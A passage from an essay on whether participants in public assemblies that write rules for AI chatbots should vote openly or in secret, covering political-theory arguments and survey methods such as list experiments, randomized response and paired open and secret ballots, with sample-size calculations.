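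Their strongest premise is that people who exercise power over others should be able to give reasons for it. Nobody can hold a voter to this without knowing how she voted. But Engelen and Nys are more cautious about abolishing secrecy. They expect open voting to put strong pressure on poorer people, who might stop voting, and they worry that others would conform or refuse to change their minds for fear of looking weak.

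Uhrenfeldt's article in the journal *Public Reason* develops their argument and then limits it. One objection is that only public officials owe people reasons. Uhrenfeldt replies that on an influential account of deliberative democracy, citizens owe one another reasons too. Another objection is that citizens could publicly justify using secret ballots and then leave their individual votes unexplained. Uhrenfeldt answers that this justifies the procedure but gives citizens no reason to leave their votes unjustified.

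Uhrenfeldt finds the charge of deceit less convincing. If a woman speaks for one candidate and votes for another, she may have changed her mind in between, and even an open vote wouldn't show why. Uhrenfeldt takes the problem more seriously in small groups, where members could agree on how to share some money and then break the agreement in a secret vote. The groups seated at an assembly's tables are about that size, but members who only discuss what a chatbot should do haven't promised one another anything.

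Uhrenfeldt's strongest premise is that deliberative democrats value discussion for different reasons. Some think citizens owe one another reasons as a matter of respect, and secrecy still conflicts with their view. Others value discussion because it leads to better decisions. They have grounds to oppose secret voting only if it makes decisions worse, and given Chambers's worry about shallow reasons, Uhrenfeldt doesn't think anyone has shown that it does. Uhrenfeldt does not claim that secret voting makes decisions better.

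Seglow argues in *Against the Secret Ballot* that knowing one another's electoral preferences is an integral part of the democratic ideal. This defense of open voting does not rely on better discussion. If it is right, open voting could be worthwhile even if it made nobody's answers wiser, but it would then give an AI developer no reason to expect better guidance from answers given in public.

Uhrenfeldt's two purposes also matter for AI. A company that wants to find out what people value can accept secret answers if they are more informative, but one that claims public authority for its model needs reasons it can show users. It doesn't need to attach names to those reasons, since users can judge an argument for a rule without knowing who voted for it. Hewitt and colleagues' case for deliberative polls likewise favors opinions people form after hearing others, but it doesn't require anyone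 to announce a final opinion to the room.

### One rule, three ways of endorsing it

The arguments are easier to compare when applied to one participant. Her group is discussing the rule "The chatbot should tell users when they are wrong, even if they would rather not hear it." Everyone who has spoken likes it, and the moderator will record her as a supporter too.

Suppose first that she raises her hand for the rule but doesn't believe in it. She uses the chatbot to settle arguments with her husband and wants it to take her side. Mill would be glad that she was too embarrassed to vote for this, and Goodin would probably want to leave her wish out of the count. But her raised hand is counted as support for a rule she doesn't believe in.

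Imagine a group of 100 people in which 60 sincerely support the rule, 20 oppose it for selfish reasons and 20 oppose it for reasons they could defend. The result depends on how the organiser treats the opponents:

| What happens | Support for the rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes in secret | 60 of 100 = 60% |
| The selfish opponents' votes don't count | 60 of 80 = 75% |
| The selfish opponents vote for the rule in public | 80 of 100 = 80% |
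| All the opponents vote for the rule in public | 100 of 100 = 100% |

So even a developer who accepts Goodin's argument should not treat the public figure as the filtered one. The secret figure isn't filtered either, because it counts selfish and principled opposition alike. To get 75%, the developer would have to know why people opposed the rule. The arguments for publicity only partly succeed here. The audience has kept a selfish wish from counting against the rule, but Mill, Brennan and Pettit wanted voters to express their honest judgment of the common good, and she hasn't done so.

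Now suppose that she sincerely believes in the rule but doesn't live by it. She thinks people should hear when they are wrong, herself included, yet in private she gives the best ratings to replies that flatter her. The arguments for publicity fit this case best. If the developer relied on her ratings, it would train a system to flatter her, whereas her public statement expresses the standard she wants to meet. Goodin similarly argues that smokers' repeated failed attempts to quit are better evidence of their deeper preferences than their continued smoking.

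Even so, she might state that standard without an audience. If a private form asked her how the chatbot should behave, she would probably endorse the rule there too, even though her ratings conflict with it. An audience would help if she filled in the form as a customer and thought of other users only when people were watching. In the experiments, voting in public usually made people somewhat more generous, which suggests that this can happen. But she might also favor the rule mainly for other people, so the developer would do well to ask whether she would accept it in her own conversations.

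Finally, suppose she opposes the rule for a reason she could defend. She thinks a chatbot shouldn't contradict a dying man who takes comfort in his faith. Because the others are enthusiastic about the rule, she says nothing, and they take her silence for agreement.

The arguments for publicity fit this case worst. The pressure that Mill considered steadying helps dissenters who go on to speak, but it has driven her out of the discussion. Mill also hoped that a dishonest majority would feel shame before an honest minority, but a majority can't feel shame before a minority it doesn't know exists. Brennan and Pettit want voters to be able to defend their choices. She could defend hers, although listeners who don't share her respect for religious faith might not be persuaded. A secret ballot would at least record her opposition, but not her reason for it.

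### Rules for others and rules for private use

Like a vote, a rule used in training affects other people, and Mill's argument is in one respect stronger for AI than for elections. Lever finds it odd to call voters trustees for their fellow voters, because people normally hold trusts for those who can't act for themselves. Most chatbot users are much closer to being in that position, since they had no say in the chatbot's constitution. Mill suggested that a man's wife and daughters, who had no vote, were entitled to know whether he supported candidates who would improve women's rights. Similarly, a user might want to know who decided how her chatbot should treat her.

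The duty to explain the rules in public may fall mainly on the developer, though. In the 2023 exercise, the organisers settled the final list of principles and the developer trained the model on it. If we apply Lever's distinction, the developer resembles a legislator and the participants resemble voters, so the participants can keep their answers private.

A constitution also governs many conversations that mostly affect one person. Mill accepted secret ballots in private clubs because a member voting on an applicant decides only whom he wants to associate with, and his own inclination is reason enough. Elster makes a similar distinction between the market and politics. Consumers may choose as they like if the options differ only in how they affect the consumer, but other people can object to a citizen's preferences because political choices affect them too.

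The answer may depend on the rule. When a rule covers whether a chatbot may help with fraud or harassment, a participant's personal convenience should count for little because the victims are other people. The developer has good reason to prefer judgments that have survived public discussion, though it might still collect them privately to include people who kept quiet during the discussion. For rules about jokes or the length of answers, what people privately enjoy is more relevant than what they would defend in front of a group.

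Even then, a participant's private answer is only about her own use. If 60% of participants privately want short answers, that is a weak reason to impose them on everyone else when the software could let each user choose. The Collective Intelligence Project hopes that communities will train models on their own values. Participants and users would then overlap more, but some users who took no part would still disagree.

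Many rules fall between these examples. A chatbot that flatters one user may affect nobody else, but one that flatters millions could make them worse at listening to each other. People can reasonably disagree about whether a rule about flattery is a private matter, and choosing between the visible and private figures would not settle the disagreement.

A procedure can also collect both public and private answers. Vermeule, in *Open-Secret Voting*, considers procedures with two votes, one open and one secret. If support for a rule about flattery fell from 80% in the open vote to 60% in the secret one, the developer would still have to find out why. Some of the people who withdrew their support may want to be flattered, while others may have an objection that nobody has raised in public.

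## How could an exercise measure or reduce audience effects?

An organiser can measure an audience effect by randomly choosing whose answers other people will see. Suppose an exercise asks whether a chatbot should refuse to tell jokes about ethnic groups, a question on which most participants can guess the respectable answer. Everyone first answers on a private online form, then discusses the question in a group of ten. The discussion is in writing because voices would reveal who is talking.

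### An experiment with names and votes

The organiser randomly picks half of the groups to see a real name beside each statement, while the other half see only the statements. After the discussion, half of the groups of each kind vote visibly, with each member's name shown next to her vote once everyone has chosen. The rest vote in secret and learn only the total across all secret-voting groups. No group learns whether its vote will be visible until the discussion is over, because someone who expected a visible vote might argue differently. A few weeks later, an outside survey firm privately asks everyone the same question again.

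The organiser can then make several comparisons:

- Among groups with the same rule about names, the difference between visible and secret votes is the audience effect on the vote. These groups had the same kind of discussion, so on average they should have heard similar arguments.
- Among groups that voted in secret, a difference between named and unnamed groups has to come from the discussion. Names may have stopped people from writing objections, so that others never read them, or made people reluctant to abandon a position they had defended.
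- If the gap between visible and secret votes is larger in the named groups, people may be afraid of contradicting what they wrote under their own names.
- Raters who don't know which groups used names could judge what position each statement takes, and the organiser could compare this with the writer's earlier private form to measure candour.

The later interview helps separate audience effects from persuasion. In this table of invented results, 70% of participants agreed with the rule before the discussion.

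| Visible vote | Secret vote | Weeks later, after a visible vote | Weeks later, after a secret vote | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Persuasion, with no audience effect on the vote |
| 76% | 70% | 70% | 70% | An audience effect of 6 points, with no persuasion |
| 86% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Persuasion worth 10 points and an audience effect of 6 |
| 86% | 80% | 86% | 80% | Being seen changed some people's minds |
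| 86% | 86% | 70% | 70% | Unclear |

In the last row, the discussion may have persuaded people only briefly, or they may not have believed that the secret vote was secret. Even in the first row, the use of names may have kept objections out of the discussion, so that people were sincerely persuaded by a one-sided exchange. The organiser could check for this by comparing the later answers of named and unnamed groups.

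### How many people it would take

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people needed in each arm, meaning each of the two sets being compared:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares who agree. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. An organiser might want to distinguish 86% agreement from 80%, because a statement with 86% in both opinion groups would have entered the 2023 constitution and one with 80% would not. The formula then gives

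n = 7.85 × (0.1204 + 0.1600) / 0.0036 ≈ 611

This assumes that people answer independently, but members of a discussion group influence one another, so ten people from one group provide less information than ten people who answer independently. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. With groups of ten and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and each arm needs about 886 people. If ρ were 0.10, each arm would need about 1,160.

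So even a simple comparison of visible and secret votes requires about 1,222 people without groups and 1,772 with them. An exercise with 1,000 participants, about the size of the one in 2023, would be too small for either, with a 72% chance of detecting the 6-point difference without groups and a 56% chance with them.

In the full experiment, 1,772 people would be enough to compare all the visible votes with all the secret ones. Measuring the effect of names on secret votes involves only half of the groups, so detecting a 6-point effect would take about 3,500 people. Testing whether the gap between visible and secret votes differs by 6 points between named and unnamed groups would take about 7,100. Some participants will also skip the later interview. If 85% return, as in the Finnish nuclear power experiment, the organiser would need to start with about 2,080 people to end with 1,772.

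Two changes would make the test of visible votes feasible with 1,000 people. First, after the discussion, the software could randomly choose which individual members' votes to show, instead of treating the whole group alike. People who heard the same discussion would then be in both arms, which removes the need for the correction. Randomising individuals doesn't work for testing names, because everyone in a group reads the same discussion. Second, the organiser could use the first private form to adjust for people's initial views. If first and final answers had a correlation of 0.6, the number of people needed would fall by 36%, from 611 to about 391 per arm.

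### Hiding an answer in a list

A participant who distrusts the organiser may adjust her answer even when answers are secret. Some survey methods deal with this by making it hard for anyone, including the AI company, to work out what an individual thinks.

In a list experiment, people report only how many items on a list apply to them. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) gives an example from a survey after Kenya's 2007 election. One group heard four harmless items, such as reading the newspaper almost every day to follow the campaign. Another group heard the same four plus an item about having voted for a party or politician in return for money. The published counts average 1.73 items in the first group and 1.96 in the second. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference of 0.23 suggests that about 23% of people had voted in return for money,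 but nobody can tell which people.

An AI exercise could add "A chatbot should be free to tell jokes about ethnic groups" to four statements that nobody minds endorsing, and ask participants only how many of the five they agree with. A count of five reveals all of a participant's answers, so the organiser has to choose a set of statements that few people would accept in full.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because only half of the participants see the sensitive item and the other items add noise to their answers. With 2,000 people, Blair and colleagues calculate a typical error of 4.1 percentage points for a list experiment, against 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question. With 1,000 people, comparing the two methods would reliably detect a bias only if it were larger than 16 points, well above the 5 to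 10 points that seem plausible for a sensitive question about AI.

A list experiment can still be worthwhile if the organiser only wants the best estimate of private support. According to a correction in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a direct question asked of 1,000 people has to be off by more than 5.6 points before a list experiment can be expected to be more accurate. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. Giving everyone two different lists, only one of which contains the sensitive item, roughly halves the variance.

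A list experiment still couldn't measure group-aware consensus, because that requires a separate estimate for each opinion group. With 2,000 people, a list experiment reliably detects a difference between two groups only if it exceeds about 20 points. Participants may also find the task tedious. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the research network EGAP, warns that some people give a number that seems reasonable instead of counting the items.

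### Letting a die give some of the answers

Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, trace another method to a 1965 paper by Warner. The participant uses a randomising device, such as a coin, and keeps the outcome to herself. In a version with a die, she says "no" if she rolls a 1 and "yes" if she rolls a 6, whatever she thinks. On any other roll she answers truthfully. If π is the true share who agree, then

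observed agreement = 1/6 + (4/6)π

If 70% say "yes", the organiser subtracts 1/6 and divides by 4/6 to get π = 0.80.

The die gives only partial deniability to someone who says "no" to this popular rule. Of every 100 participants, 20 oppose the rule, and about 17 of them say "no". About 13 supporters also say "no" because they roll a 1. An observer who hears a "no" should therefore infer about a 56% chance that the speaker opposes the rule, compared with 100% without the die.

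The method needs fewer participants than a list experiment. At 80% true support, it needs about three times as many as a direct question that everyone answers honestly. But it depends heavily on participants following the instructions, and a supporter of a rule against ethnic jokes may feel wrong saying "no" to it, even when the roll requires that answer. If one in five people who roll a 1 says "yes" anyway, the estimate rises by 5 points, about as much as the audience effect the organiser is looking for. Participants also have to understand why a die makes them safer. On a website, it would be better for them to roll a real die of their own, since they may suspect that the software records virtual rolls. Blair, Imai and Zhou found surprisingly few applications of the technique.

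Researchers can sometimes check such methods against a real vote. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro did this with Mississippi's 2011 referendum on the "Personhood Amendment". According to Zhou (2019), a direct question understated the "No" vote by more than 20 points. There are no official referendums on how a chatbot should behave, so an AI exercise would need to hold its own secret ballot for comparison.

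### Voting on the same question twice

An organiser could also ask the same people to vote openly and in secret. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham suggested this for assemblies whose members might be under hidden influence. In his example, a Polish council under Russian pressure voted on whether to give an army independent leadership. The proposal lost the open vote 114 to 148 but won the secret one 140 to 122. Bentham took the secret vote to show what the council really wanted.

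Vermeule objects that the open vote would then be pointless, and that a follower of Mill could just as well call the open vote the true one. He defends holding both votes as a way of getting a second opinion from the same people. At best, people give judgments they are prepared to answer for in the open vote and judgments free of outside pressure in the secret one.

The two totals can also reveal how people avoid taking a position. In 1964, the congress of the Universal Postal Union voted on expelling South Africa over apartheid:

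| | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open vote | 58 | 30 | 26 |
| Secret vote | 56 | 58 | 3 |

Support barely changed, but opposition nearly doubled and abstentions almost disappeared. The totals don't show how individual delegates voted, but many opponents seem to have abstained in public. An AI exercise that compared only the "agree" votes would miss this, so it should report passes separately.

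Asking everyone twice, once in an open vote and once in a secret one, takes far fewer people than comparing separate groups. Suppose 8% of participants support a rule only in the open vote and 2% support it only in the secret one. Detecting that 6-point gap would take about 210 people, or about 305 with the correction for groups of ten. The organiser doesn't have to link anyone's two ballots, because she can subtract each group's secret total from its open total and see how much the gap varies between groups.

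However, the gap may not equal the audience effect. Participants' wish to be consistent can make it too small, and the moral licensing studied by Hong and colleagues can make it too large. Vermeule mentions having participants cast both votes at the same time. They then can't learn from the open result before they vote in secret, but they still know that they are answering twice.

Vermeule also warns that people may use the open vote for posturing if only the secret one counts. He thinks the procedure suits advisory bodies best, since a body that makes binding decisions needs a rule for what happens when the two votes differ. Most AI exercises are advisory, so the developer could receive both results. But he recommends the procedure only for pooling judgments about a shared problem, not for adding up preferences. By that standard, it fits the question of whether a chatbot should explain how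 to pick a lock, which is at least partly a matter of judgment, better than the question of how many jokes it should make, which is mostly a matter of taste.

### Making participants less exposed

Blair, Coppock and Moor argue that a sensitive question biases someone's answer only if four conditions hold: she has an audience in mind, thinks it can at least roughly work out her answer, thinks she knows which answer it prefers, and expects to suffer in some way for giving a different one. An organiser could therefore prevent the bias by removing any one of these conditions.

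Collecting private answers before the discussion records what people think before they have heard the group. The organiser can also share the totals, so that people with an unpopular view learn whether others hold it too. Vermeule describes a law faculty at the University of Michigan that takes a secret straw poll on tenure cases, then discusses them and votes openly. Supporters sometimes learn from the poll that there is opposition they hadn't noticed, and the discussion becomes more thorough. But a lone dissenter in a group of ten can also learn from the totals that the other nine disagree with her. Even if the organiser withholds the totals, people who have committed to an answer on a form may spend the discussion defending it, as the subjects of Tetlock and colleagues did.

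Luskin and colleagues favour banning shows of hands because a ban makes it harder to see which side is winning. But Vermeule thinks that having to vote forces people to weigh the considerations they have heard, and that they can learn from the votes of others whose judgment they respect. Having each participant fill in a form halfway through would still make them weigh those considerations, without revealing anyone's position, but they could not learn from each other's votes.

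A secret final ballot lets people vote differently from how they spoke. On an Alaskan council that helped appoint judges, all seven members once spoke in favour of a candidate, who then lost the secret vote 4–3. Four members had voted against their own speeches, and nobody could ask them why. The council switched to open voting. Secrecy can also hide bad motives. When figure skating made its judges' scores anonymous after a scandal at the 2002 Olympics, skaters with a compatriot on the panel gained a larger advantage than before. Assembly members have less to gain from favouritism, but an illustrator voting on image generators has an interest to protect. In a group of ten, a unanimous result also reveals every vote, so organisers should publish only totals combined across many groups.

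An organiser could recover the missing reasons by asking each voter to explain her choice in a sentence or two, then publishing the explanations in random order without names. However, readers couldn't question the author of an objection, and anonymity in discussion has other drawbacks. A reason that mentions the writer's job and home town may identify her, but removing those details can make the reason less convincing. A voter who expects her explanation to be published is also writing for an audience again, even though her name is withheld.

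### Participants have to believe the promise

All of these protections depend on whether participants believe in them. Every US state provides for a secret ballot in its laws or constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Policy Fundamentals* (2024). Yet in a US survey by the political scientist Alan Gerber and his co-authors, 25% of respondents doubted that their ballots were secret.

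The share of people who doubt ballot secrecy depends on how researchers ask. *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty and colleagues, 2019) analysed a December 2010 survey run by mostly the same researchers. About 12% of respondents said their choices did not stay secret, but 36% thought politicians, union officials or employers could find out their choices without much difficulty.

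Among people who had voted in person, 11% remembered identifying information on their ballot, and half of those mentioned a code, such as a voter identification number. A participant in an online exercise who sees a random ID on her screen might well suspect that it leads back to her, although it is there to replace her name. People who had never voted had more doubts than recent voters, so doubts may also be common in an assembly, where nearly everyone is taking part for the first time. Voters who filled in a ballot at home often did so with others present, and an organiser can't prevent this when people take part from home.

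Explaining secrecy protections can change behaviour. Gerber, Huber and colleagues sent registered voters letters about ballot secrecy before the 2010 election (*Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout*). Turnout rose among people with no record of voting, but apparently not among those who had voted before. Similar letters had no effect in Mississippi, so an organiser can't assume that written reassurance will work.

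An organizer can ask participants afterwards who they think could see their answers. Doubts about whether the ballot is secret make an audience effect harder to detect as well as harder to prevent. If a quarter of the people in the secret-ballot groups vote as though others were watching, a true effect of 6 points shrinks to a measured difference of 4.5. Detecting that would take about 1,520 people per arm instead of 886.
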